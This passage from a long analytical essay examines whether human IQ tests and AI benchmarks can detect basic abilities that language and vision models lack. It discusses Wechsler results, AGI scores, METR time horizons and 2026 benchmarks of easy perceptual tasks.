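Even without measurement invariance, a pass can be evidence that a machine has an ability. As explained earlier, its strength depends on how often machines without the ability pass. Suppose a machine has even odds of having some shared ability, and that 80% of machines with the ability pass a test. If only 10% of machines without it pass, the probability that a machine that passed has the ability is

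$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.1} \approx 0.89$$

If 70% of machines without the ability pass, the probability that a machine that passes has the ability is only 0.53. The same pass rate among people without the ability hardly matters, because the table assumes that 99.9% of people have it.

| Test-taker | Pass rate without the ability | Probability of having it after a pass | Probability of having it after a fail |
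|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 10% | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Person | 70% | 99.91% | 99.85% |
| Machine | 10% | 89% | 18% |
| Machine | 70% | 53% | 40% |

Practically everyone can keep track of hidden objects, including people who score low on IQ tests, so a high score adds very little to our confidence that a person can do it. People who hear that a model scored as well as a bright adult may assume that it also has a bright adult's other abilities, but that assumption comes from what they know about humans, not from the score.

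To interpret a machine's pass, we would need to know how often test-takers without the ability pass. Human norms don't provide this. The norms for the fourth edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, the most widely used IQ test for adults, come from 2,200 people, so if one person in a thousand lacks an ability, the sample would include about two of them. Even their results wouldn't help much, since a machine without the ability may reach the answer in ways that no human can. Sanghi and Dowe's program is better evidence, because it clearly lacked nearly everything that people share. Its near-average scores suggest that machines without those abilities can often pass tests made up of familiar types of question.

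### Language models take the Wechsler test

In *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI* (2024), Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues gave ten language models parts of the Wechsler scale, an IQ test. They turned the spoken questions into text and gave the picture puzzles to the six models that could take images. Two clinical psychologists scored the answers using the norms for people aged 25 to 29. The researchers had to leave out a task in which people copy patterns with real blocks, and they found no fair way to give the tests of speed. None of the models got a full IQ score, because that requires a speed score.

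They did get separate scores, on the same scale as IQ, for verbal comprehension, working memory and perceptual reasoning:

| Model | Verbal comprehension | Working memory | Perceptual reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 136 | 150 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 141 | 150 | 58 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 114 | 139 | 50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 | 145 | 81 |

Verbal and perceptual scores differed by 64 to 89 points for all six models that took both parts. Only about 0.2% of the people in the norming sample had gaps that large. GPT-4o scored near the top of the human range on two parts and near the bottom on the third, yet a plain average of its three scores would be 116, which in a person would suggest someone fairly bright at most things.

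The high scores are as hard to interpret as the low ones. In one of the working-memory tests, a person repeats a list of digits that an examiner reads out. This is difficult because the person hears each digit only once and has to remember it. A language model still has the whole list in front of it when it answers, like a person reading the digits off a card. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues acknowledge that turning some of the tests into text gave the models this advantage. In the factor model, the language models therefore have a higher constant for a reason unrelated to memory.

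An AI can also be strong in one ability and weak in another, even when the two go together in people. Gemini Nano, a small model designed to run on phones, could repeat nine digits in order but could reverse no more than three. About 1% of people have a gap that wide. If a person repeated nine digits, we could reasonably expect them to reverse far more than three.

Some wrong answers had little to do with what the test was supposed to measure. The researchers kept phrases such as "Listen" from the original instructions, and some models replied that they couldn't hear, or said "Okay, I'm listening!" and did nothing more.

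The low perceptual scores raise a similar difficulty. All six models scored at the very bottom on a task in which people say what is missing from a picture, such as a woman's shadow when the sign beside her casts one. Noticing this takes some understanding of how light and objects behave. But a model that knows people cast shadows could still fail because it can't make out the picture.

### The same puzzle in words and pictures

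Two years later, many of the same researchers found a way to separate these explanations. In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) wrote new tests modelled on the Wechsler ones that can be made much harder. One consists of 39 puzzles about balanced scales. In a typical easy puzzle, three triangles balance three crosses, and the test-taker has to work out what will balance one triangle. The researchers made one version in words and another in pictures, using the same kind of equations for both. A model that can solve the puzzles in words but not in pictures probably has trouble with the pictures, not the algebra.

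They gave these and other new tests to six of Google's Gemini models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three of them, from the oldest to the newest:

| Task | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance puzzles in words | 46% | 90% | 97% |
| Balance puzzles in pictures | 31% | 69% | 97% |
| Completing a visual pattern | 29% | 62% | 80% |
| Finding what is wrong with a picture | 53% | 63% | 80% |

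Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better with words than with pictures, but in Gemini 3.1 Pro the difference had disappeared. The weakness with pictures, which in 2024 looked most like a missing human ability, had shrunk a great deal by early 2026. The score for finding what is wrong with a picture rose from 53% to 80%, which is unlikely to be chance even with only 49 pictures. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues, who report these figures, still emphasise the unevenness. They say the models' ability to organise what they see has largely stagnated, and suggest that larger models and more data may not be enough to fix it, but this doesn't fit their figures well.

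It is harder to tell whether any of it remains. The new tests have no human norms, because the researchers used the oldest Gemini model as their standard of comparison, so we don't know whether ordinary adults would get nearly all the pictures right or also get about 80%. The working-memory tests are far from comparable with those given to people. They include lists of up to 1,600 digits, compared with a maximum of nine on the Wechsler scale, and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes. This is a real capability, but it doesn't tell us how much a model remembers once the list is gone.

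### A definition with ten abilities

In October 2025, 33 researchers released *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which defines AGI as an AI with at least the range and level of mental abilities of a well-educated adult. To measure AI, they used a list of abilities based on Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which groups human abilities according to factor analyses of many kinds of test. Most major IQ tests now follow the theory to some extent.

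Each of ten broad abilities counts for 10% of an "AGI score":

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
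| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the project also gives scores for only these two models. GPT-5's total is more than a year old, so we can infer little from it about the best systems at the end of 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results on the picture tests suggest that at least the visual score would now be higher.

The most striking result is GPT-5's score of zero for storing memories. To test this, an examiner tells the AI something, such as a short story or several people's names, then asks about it in a new session after the equivalent of 48 hours of other experiences, without letting the AI look anything up. H.M., the surgical patient described earlier, would have failed too, so these tests detect a memory loss that his IQ score didn't reflect.

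The theory behind the list, like other factor analyses, misses abilities that everyone shares. Hendrycks and colleagues partly make up for this by adding tests that ordinary human batteries don't include, many of them AI benchmarks. In one, the AI watches short animated scenes and says whether they are physically possible, a task similar to Baillargeon's experiment in which infants saw a screen seem to pass through a box. In another, it watches a video of a room and works out where the stove would be for someone facing the window. They also test how often an AI makes up facts, which hardly anyone would think to measure in an IQ test.

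These additions have very little effect on the total. Recognising impossible events is one of five perception tasks. An AI gets 2% for being good at one of them and 4% for being good at all five, so an AI that failed only this task would have an AGI score of 98%. If it also failed the tests of common sense, spatial navigation and understanding what other people think, it would still have 93%. These four abilities come closest to what infants learn about objects, places and minds, and a person who had none of them could hardly live independently. We also can't tell from the published scores which of the four GPT-5 has. Its 2% for perception means only that it was good at some of the five tasks.

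Other parts of the score still rank AIs against people. For two parts of the reasoning score, the AI takes a test like Raven's Progressive Matrices, once in words and once in pictures. It gets nothing if its result falls in the bottom half of the human population, and full marks only if it falls in the top tenth. Half of all adults would therefore get nothing for either part, although they have all the abilities that people share. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a score of 100% represents a highly proficient person, not a typical one, so the 43% that GPT-5 is missing includes both abilities that nearly everyone has and skills that many people lack.

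The group recommends reporting all ten scores instead of a single number, because an AI could score 90% overall and still be seriously impaired by having no long-term memory. They also give each ability equal weight because they doubt that the correlations between abilities in humans hold for AI. People who are good at on-the-spot reasoning tend to do well on other mental tests, but the same may not be true of machines. Here the group concedes much of what Sühr and colleagues argue. They use a list of abilities based on how people differ to decide what to test, but they don't assume that those abilities are related in the same way in an AI.

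### Why start from human tests at all

Hendrycks and colleagues have a reasonable defence of this approach. Humans are the only example we have of general intelligence, and psychologists have spent more than a century checking and revising their list of human abilities. No list of machine abilities has been checked nearly as thoroughly. A researcher who starts without the human list may test only what AI developers already care about, and could easily forget to check whether a model remembers yesterday's conversation.

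Testing abilities separately also makes it harder for a strength to hide a weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how developers give models very long inputs to make up for their lack of lasting memory, and let them search the web to make up for unreliable recall. The models then do well on many practical tasks, so people may not notice these weaknesses.

A psychometric definition of AGI is harder to satisfy than one based on impressive results. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) considered the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he found that only definitions based on task performance supported the claim, while the psychometric definition did not. One person did all the scoring, so the result is more an informed judgement than a measurement,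 but it illustrates why a profile of abilities is useful.

Psychologists' list of human abilities, however well checked, can suggest where to look for an AI's weaknesses but can't guarantee that it covers them all. Researchers have to add missing abilities deliberately, as Hendrycks and colleagues did with their videos of impossible events.

Sühr and colleagues would rather develop new tests and theories specifically for AI. They want researchers to find out how models differ from one another before giving those differences names like "intelligence". Their advice to stop using human tests goes too far if it rules out using them as criterion-referenced tests. A model that solves a new kind of balance puzzle has shown that it can solve that puzzle, whatever its score would mean in a person. But researchers should stop reporting percentiles for models, because a percentile suggests that the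 model resembles people who got the same score.

Sühr and colleagues also point out that machines are easier to experiment on than people. Researchers can give the same model a question many times, change the order of the answers, or control what it learns before the test. For example, they could train one model on thousands of examples of a puzzle, withhold all such examples from another, and compare how often each solves it. This would show how much practice alone can raise the pass rate and help estimate how often a machine without the ability would pass.

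## Whether AI benchmarks miss abilities in the same way

Norming is one of the steps that remove shared abilities from IQ. Developers don't norm benchmarks, so if every model improves, every score goes up. But people still choose the questions, and researchers still study how the scores differ, so both of these steps could remove shared abilities from benchmarks too.

### Questions that models can't answer

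Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in January 2025, is a good example of how people make a hard benchmark. Nearly a thousand experts wrote questions at the limits of their subjects. The organisers first tested each question on several leading models, rejected it if the models did well, and sent the rest to human reviewers. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions hard enough for human review, and the final version has 2,500.

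A trial on people would eliminate the question about the ball behind the sofa, but a trial on models would do so only if the models got it right, so this filter favours questions that reveal a missing ability. The problem is that people are less likely to propose easy questions for the trial in the first place. The organisers wanted expert-level questions, and a classicist who wants to defeat a language model is more likely to submit an obscure inscription than a question about a sofa.

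HellaSwag, a benchmark from 2019, has 10,042 items, most of which people find easy. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) quotes one about a woman outside with a bucket and a dog that is trying to avoid a bath. The model has to choose the most plausible continuation, which is that she gets the dog wet and it runs away again. The wrong answers were chosen to fool the models of the time but not people. By 2023 GPT-4 was scoring about 95%, as high as people do.

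Developers then call a benchmark saturated and move on to a harder one. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) mention in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* that leading models had reached about 90% on MMLU, a large set of academic exam questions, by late 2024. On the harder GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, experts average about 70% and the best models were already scoring 85–88%. Each replacement tends to be harder for people as well, so benchmarks move further from what everyone can do. This is a problem if models passed an easy benchmark because they had seen similar questions in training, rather than because they had acquired the abilities it tests, since developers who have moved on may never find out.

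Questions that every model fails stay in a benchmark, but they don't help anyone compare models. They are also easily dropped when researchers shorten a benchmark to save money. Researchers often choose which questions to keep by how earlier models did on them, and a question with the same result for every model gives them no information for that choice. *Scales++* (2025) instead chooses questions by the abilities they require.

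### One factor across hundreds of models

Researchers have also applied factor analysis to AI models, treating each model like a person taking a set of tests. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) used results from early language models such as GPT-3. Ilić and Gignac used a public leaderboard, after removing thousands of near-copies. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed more recent results.

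| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33%, 31% and 17% for three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | About 66% for a general factor |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% for a single factor |

Ilić and Gignac say that in people, the general factor explains 40–50% of the variance in test scores. The three studies used different tests and methods, so the table doesn't show that models are becoming more alike.

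Burnell and colleagues found separate factors for comprehension, for predicting the next word and for reasoning, rather than a single general factor, although most of their tests correlated positively (0.56 on average). Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting text, a difference that a single score would hide. However, the study covered only 29 models, which is very few for this kind of analysis, and the three factors fitted the data poorly. Ilić and Gignac sorted their tests into four human abilities, but *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that no statistical model based on those abilities fitted acceptably. The model that did fit acceptably had a general factor and a second factor that mixed reading and writing with specialist knowledge.

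The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines scores from many benchmarks into one number for each model. It uses item response theory to estimate the benchmarks' difficulty and the models' ability together. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that this number is hard to interpret because it isn't tied to anything outside the benchmarks.

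A strong general factor might look like evidence of one broad ability, but it could largely reflect how much data and computing power went into each model. The models in Burnell and colleagues' study ranged from 0.4 billion to 530 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and the logarithm of size had a correlation of 0.70 with comprehension. Mixing old and new models has a similar effect. Suppose that two benchmarks have a correlation of only 0.3 within each of two equally large generations of models, and that the newer generation is three standard deviations better on both. By the formula given earlier for combined groups, the correlation across all the models is

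$$\frac{0.3 + 3^2/4}{1 + 3^2/4} \approx 0.78$$

Size can't be the whole explanation, because it accounted for only about 25% of the variance in Ilić and Gignac's general factor.

### When every model lacks the same thing

Most leading language models have similar designs, and their developers train them on much of the same text. They could therefore all lack an ability, just as people all have one, and correlations between benchmarks would not reveal it. Suppose that a fifth of the questions on each of two benchmarks require an ability that no model has. If a model would otherwise score $X$ on one and $Y$ on the other, and the rest of the questions are equally hard, it now scores $0.8X$ and $0.8Y$. But

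$$\text{corr}(0.8X,\ 0.8Y) = \text{corr}(X,\ Y)$$

so a factor analyst would find the same general factor as before.

No model could score above 80%, and developers who saw model after model stop there would probably look at the remaining questions. This gives percentage scores an advantage over IQ. However, a ceiling can also appear because the answer key contains mistakes, and no ceiling appears if the benchmark has no questions that require the ability.

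Haznitrama and colleagues tried a task that the usual benchmarks don't include. A program hides a token in one of eight boxes, and the player has to find it without reopening boxes already known to be empty. The program then hides the next token in another box. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 11 people tested averaged 0.96 with pictures of the boxes. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41, even though, unlike the people, it could consult a full record of its earlier moves. Its score varied greatly over three identical runs. Gemini 3 Pro got a perfect score, so not all models lack this ability.

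The researchers combined this task with a card-sorting task and a version of Raven's matrices. Models' overall results had a correlation of 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks, though this figure is imprecise because it comes from only ten models. The benchmarks predicted quite well which models would do better on the new tasks, but they didn't show that a model good at mathematics might lose track of a few boxes.

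### Why people have a general factor

One explanation of $g$ is that human minds have much the same basic design. Nearly everyone can see, remember last week and understand speech, so although mental tests differ in subject matter, a test-taker usually has the basic abilities needed to attempt them. AI systems can differ far more. For example, a chess engine and a translation program can't do each other's tasks. If researchers included many such specialised programs in a factor analysis, the correlations between tests would fall and some would probably become negative.

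A common plan doesn't by itself explain why people tend to do consistently well or badly across tests that rely on different parts of the brain, because each part could vary independently of the others. Something that affects many parts at once must also vary between people. One possibility is the quality of neurons, since the whole brain uses them. This would fit the finding that people with higher $g$ also tend to react faster. Differences in data and computing power might have the same effect among language models.

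If this is right, we would expect language models to show a general factor because they are built alike and differ in scale, regardless of which abilities they all lack.

### Measuring difficulty by human time

METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that tests AI models, measures difficulty by how long a task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the people it times work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and have about five years of experience on average. METR then gives a model tasks of many different lengths and fits a curve to its successes and failures. Nguyen and Fithian write METR's original version as

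$$\log\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right) = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes people time $t$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are numbers fitted for that model. The model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. When $p$ is 0.5, the left side is zero, so the horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$. GPT-4's time horizon was about 4 minutes.

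The best models had horizons of about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

An ability that people use instantly adds almost nothing to a task's length. Suppose a two-hour programming job includes a glance at a picture to see which of two boxes is in front of the other. The glance takes about one second out of 7,200, so the job counts as no harder than it would without the picture, but a model that can't tell which box is in front will fail the job.

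A defender of the measure can reply that this failure counts against the model. That is true, and we can estimate by how much. Suppose that each doubling in length halves a model's odds of success, so that a model with a horizon of $h$ has a chance of $h/(h+t)$ on a task of length $t$. If it lacks an ability that a fraction $s$ of tasks of every length require, it succeeds half the time when

$$(1-s)\,\frac{h}{h+t} = \frac{1}{2}, \quad \text{so} \quad t = h(1-2s)$$

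If a tenth of the tasks require an ability that a model lacks, its horizon drops from 27 hours to 21.6 hours. If half of them require it, the horizon drops to zero. At the current rate of progress, horizons grow from 21.6 to 27 hours in about five weeks. A long horizon is therefore strong evidence that a model has the abilities most of the tasks require, but weak evidence about an ability that only a few require.

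If *every* model lacked the ability, all their horizons would shrink by the same factor and the doubling time would not change. The doubling time also changes little under other errors of this kind. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) recalculated it under various assumptions about how long people take and found that it moved by less than 10%. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

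METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and most involve software. To finish a long one, a model has to stick to a plan, notice when its work is going badly and understand what the person who wrote the instructions wanted. Raemon named the first two as weaknesses of early 2025 models, and the rise from one hour to 27 is good evidence that models have improved at both. It is much weaker evidence that they can keep track of an object behind a screen, because programmers rarely have to do that at work.

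The time people take on a task also seems to predict AI success less well outside software. Nguyen and Fithian say that it was a poor predictor when METR tried the same method on tasks that involve understanding videos. One possible reason is that people take in most of a scene at a glance, so their times don't reflect how much they have to understand.

Even for software tasks, the time people need doesn't fully predict whether AI will succeed. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 of METR's tasks and found that human time predicted success well overall. But tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. When a model tried the same task several times, it either always succeeded or always failed in 83% of cases, compared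 with about 60% if length were all that mattered, so something else about the tasks makes them easy or impossible for a particular model.

Like makers of other benchmarks, METR responds to progress by adding harder tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31, though it had measured human times for only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. The November update added longer tasks and some that depend more on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI, and that METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Most people couldn't design a useful test of AI either, so we learn little from this weakness about the abilities everyone shares.

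### Rating what a question requires

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 scales to produce scores that don't depend on which models exist or how long a task takes. Most of the scales measure kinds of ability or knowledge, including logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and understanding other minds. GPT-4o rated how much each of about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks demanded on every scale, from 0 to 5. A model's level on a scale is roughly the demand at which it succeeds half the time.

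The group tested 15 language models. For well-known models such as GPT-4o, the ratings predicted with about 88% accuracy whether the model would answer a question correctly. They also showed that some benchmarks don't measure quite what their makers intended. One set of civil service exam questions, meant as a test of logical reasoning, also required a lot of specialist knowledge.

These scales avoid the main problem with factor analysis, because a question keeps its rating whether all models pass it or all fail. If every model failed even the questions with a low spatial demand, the scales would show a low spatial level for every model.

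A 3 for logic and a 3 for spatial reasoning need not be equally hard, however. Romero and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, tried to fix this by tying each level to the share of the world's population who would succeed. If that share is $p$, the level is

$$L = -\log_B p$$

The base $B$ is how many times rarer success becomes with each level. With a base of 10, the levels are:

| Share of people who succeed | Level |
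|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.0004 |
| 90% | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.3 |
| 10% | 1 |
| 1% | 2 |

Nobody has given these questions to a random sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues took the results of existing tests, such as the international PISA tests for 15-year-olds, and had language models estimate how everyone else would do. To check the method, they gave the models the results of one subgroup, such as the younger participants, and had them predict the results of the whole sample. On a set of reasoning puzzles called ICAR, the predictions were off by 3 or 4 percentage points on average and correlated with the real results at more than 0.92.

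On TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science, the average error was 12 to 16 points and the correlation was only about 0.5 to 0.7. The subgroups' unadjusted results correlated at about 0.83 with those of the whole sample, so the language models apparently made the ordering of questions by difficulty worse. Neither check can show how accurate the estimates are for the whole world, because both only compare part of a sample with all of it.

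The calibration worked least well for some of the abilities closest to what infants learn. Each step up the original scales was supposed to make success ten times rarer. For knowledge, the estimate was about five times. For spatial reasoning it was close to one, so people would do almost as well on questions rated hard as on questions rated easy. For understanding other minds, questions rated harder came out as easier, probably because there were too few difficult questions. Romero and colleagues also left out every question that needed a picture.

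Even a perfectly calibrated scale would put the abilities people share close together at the bottom. A task that 90% of people can do and one that 99.9% can do differ by less than a twentieth of a level, although it would be far more surprising for a person to fail the second. Researchers can still give a model such tasks and see whether it fails. But a question that requires no spatial reasoning and one that requires only the spatial reasoning everybody has could both be rated 0, especially if the rater takes that ability for granted.

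## How AI does on tasks nearly everyone finds easy

If tests that rank people miss the abilities people share, tests of those shared abilities should reveal any that AI lacks. Researchers published at least five such tests in 2026, mainly for vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The models got many questions wrong, but how basic those failures look depends a good deal on how the researchers chose the questions.

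### Tangled lines, parked cars and neon signs

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) draws on textbooks for children under 12 and tests of visual development. Its tasks include following a line through a tangle and counting the blocks in a stack. Sixteen adults with degrees answered all 388 questions. Four groups of 20 children, aged three, six, ten and twelve and all from one school, answered only 20 of the questions.

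A second test, *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026), tested AI on tasks that children had already done. It used results from 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany. The six tasks cover vocabulary, understanding sentences, mathematics, stories about what people believe and feel, mental rotation, and matrix reasoning, which resembles Raven's matrices.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) contains questions about things that a photograph or video implies but doesn't show, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones, or why someone has stopped running after a bus. It excludes questions that could be answered from a close-up of the right part of the picture. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is much larger and includes only questions that three people had independently answered correctly.

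In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) started from a collection of widely shared social media posts about models' elementary mistakes. They wrote new questions that needed no expertise and that a leading model would look absurd getting wrong. Each question has four versions. In one, the model has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

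LEVANTE-bench, from June 2026, has no single overall score that compares models with people. The other four tests do:

| Test | Date | Questions | People's score | Best model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyVision | January 2026 | 388 | 94.1% | 49.7% (Gemini 3 Pro Preview) |
| Humanity's Sixth Sense | October 2026 | 522 | 93.1% | 53.6% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| HumanSightBench | November 2026 | 2,876 | 100%, because of how people screened the questions | 65.6%, counting a success in any of three tries (GPT-6 Astra) |
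| Humanity's First Exam | November 2026 | 544 | 90.8% | 97.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

On the 20 questions that children answered, most models scored below the average three-year-old. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored about 20 points, or four questions, below the average six-year-old.

On Humanity's First Exam the five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, which is better than the people did. A gap appears only when Kelly and colleagues require consistency. They gave each model every question six times. If it was right $c$ times, the chance that four of those six answers, picked at random, are all right is

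$$\binom{c}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}$$

A model that is right five times out of six scores 5/15, or 33%. The researchers then multiply the results for the four versions, so a single mistake can sharply lower the score for a whole set. On this measure, the five best models average 86%.

Nobody measured people's consistency in the same way. Someone with a 90.8% chance of being right on each attempt would get sixteen in a row right only 21% of the time ($0.908^{16}$). People's mistakes probably cluster on particular questions, which would raise that figure, but not above 90.8% if the other versions are equally hard. So models make mistakes on easy questions, but we don't know whether people would make fewer by this standard.

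Newer models generally do better. BabyVision's scores are from January and cover models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. One of them, Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking, scored 22%. On HumanSightBench in November, it scored 32% and GPT-6 Astra scored twice that. On the questions about following lines, GPT-6 Astra scored 84% and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 28%. On Humanity's Sixth Sense, three successive versions of Claude Opus scored 24%, 31% and 45%. BabyVision's results are therefore a poor guide to models at the end of 2026, but a large gap between models and people remained on Humanity's Sixth Sense in October.

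### Chains that looked slack

One photograph in Humanity's Sixth Sense shows horses harnessed to a blue plough. The model has to judge from how the chains hang whether they are bearing the plough's weight. GPT-6 Astra answered that they were not, because they "hang slack in drooping curves". But the chains are straight and taut, and the horses are pulling.

The rule in this answer is correct, since a drooping chain isn't pulling a plough, but the model described the picture incorrectly. We could check this by describing the photograph in words, much as researchers did with the balance puzzles. If we told the model that the chains were straight and rigid, and it answered that they were bearing the load, it would have the concept at least in verbal form.

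The explanation alone doesn't prove that the model used the rule. When Guo and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the questions without any pictures, it correctly answered that a flood had created a muddy channel and cited "torn-away banks with exposed roots", which it couldn't have seen. It might also have guessed that the plough's chains were carrying no load and then described them to match. But such guesses rarely succeed, since its overall score fell from 53.6% to 6.6% without pictures.

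Another mistake is harder to diagnose. A photograph shows a robot lying upside down with its wheels in the air, and the question is what would have to happen for the robot to move by itself. GPT-6 Sol answered that the robot needed power and a program to turn its wheels. The model may not have recognized that the robot was upside down, or it may have recognized this but failed to connect it with the fact that wheels have to touch the floor.

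Guo and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 sort 8,573 wrong answers from 24 models by cause. In 53% of them, the model had misread something visible, such as which way a person was facing. In 41%, it had missed or misread something the scene only implied. In only 5%, it had the facts right but drew the wrong conclusion. But failures of seeing and failures of understanding are hard to separate. The most common single cause, at 21%, was missing the decisive clue, and understanding a situation makes it easier to know where to look.

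Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the wrong answers in their test to visual perception. Since 58% of the questions include a picture, visual mistakes are over-represented, but by less than the 73% alone suggests. Varying how much a model reasons before it answers gives better evidence. With more reasoning, Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency score rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones. Longer reasoning helps with steps a model can carry out in words but does little to correct a misread picture.

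### Choosing questions because models fail them

Suppose a model always succeeds on 950 of 1,000 easy tasks and succeeds half the time on each of the other 50. Its accuracy is 97.5%. A researcher runs the model on each task four times and builds a benchmark from the tasks it fails at least once. The benchmark has about 47 tasks, because each of the 50 has a $1 - (1/2)^4 \approx 94\%$ chance of at least one failure. The model scores about 50% on this benchmark. Both figures are correct, but only the 97.5% describes how the model does on easy tasks in general.

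Kelly and colleagues used a similar rule. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, which lowered the models' scores. They also dropped ambiguous questions and those that fewer than three out of four people had solved, so the human average could not be lower than 75%. These cuts raised it from 80.3% on the 315 original questions to 90.8% on the 136 that remained.

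This way of selecting questions also exaggerates progress. GPT-5.5, one of the five models used for selection, scored 84.5%, against 97.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Part of that gap exists because the researchers looked for questions that GPT-5.5 would get wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol is a fairer comparison because it was not used for selection. It scored 87.2%, so its share of wrong answers was 12.8%, compared with 2.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Most of the improvement is therefore probably real.

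The way examples are selected can also make a failure look more basic than it is. Kelly and colleagues required "shock value", meaning that a mistake had to seem incompatible with the model's other abilities. Such a mistake can still have a narrow cause, like a blurred impression of small details.

Su and colleagues removed questions that models answered too easily, and they warn that their scores don't estimate how often models go wrong in everyday use. Some of the remaining questions are easy only for a patient, educated adult. One task is to count the rings in a picture that are exactly the same colour as a marked one. There are 106, and four models gave answers from 16 to 171. A person can get this right by counting carefully, but exact counting depends on number words, and some peoples, such as the Mundurucu, have none for numbers that large. About 71% of HumanSightBench consists of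 reading text or interpreting charts and shapes. Reading doesn't count as a shared ability here, because people have to be taught it and for most of history few were.

By their authors' accounts, neither BabyVision nor Humanity's Sixth Sense filtered out questions that models got right, yet both found gaps of about 40 points or more. So choosing questions that models fail can't fully explain the gaps. But some of BabyVision's questions are less basic than its name implies, such as mentally folding paper and unfolding cubes, which are standard puzzles in tests of spatial ability. The graduates scored only 78% on the cubes.

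### Tasks that nobody designed to defeat AI

We can avoid much of this bias by giving models tasks that researchers had already developed for people. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) did this with 45 vision models. One task, from an earlier study of ten people, was to recognise objects from 80 filled-in silhouettes. The models had to rely on overall shape because silhouettes have no colour or texture. Thirty-four of the models were more accurate than the people.

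HumanSightBench gives the opposite impression. In one failure that Su and colleagues discuss, zigzag stripes form a panda, and four leading models answer "cat", "tiger" or "fox". Su and colleagues suggest that the models used local clues, such as the shape of an ear, without combining them into a whole. That may be right about this picture. But researchers chose it partly because models fail on it, so it is much weaker evidence about seeing whole shapes in general than 80 silhouettes chosen for another purpose.

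The silhouettes also show that equal accuracy doesn't mean equal ways of seeing. Athreya and Malladi calculated whether models and people made mistakes on the same images, using

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Here, agreement means that both are right or both are wrong. If a person and a model are each right 80% of the time, they will agree on $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of images by chance. If they actually agree on 84%, $\kappa$ is 0.5. Of the 34 models that beat the people, only four matched people's mistakes as closely as people matched one another's. The other 30 apparently recognised shapes very well, but in a somewhat different way from people.

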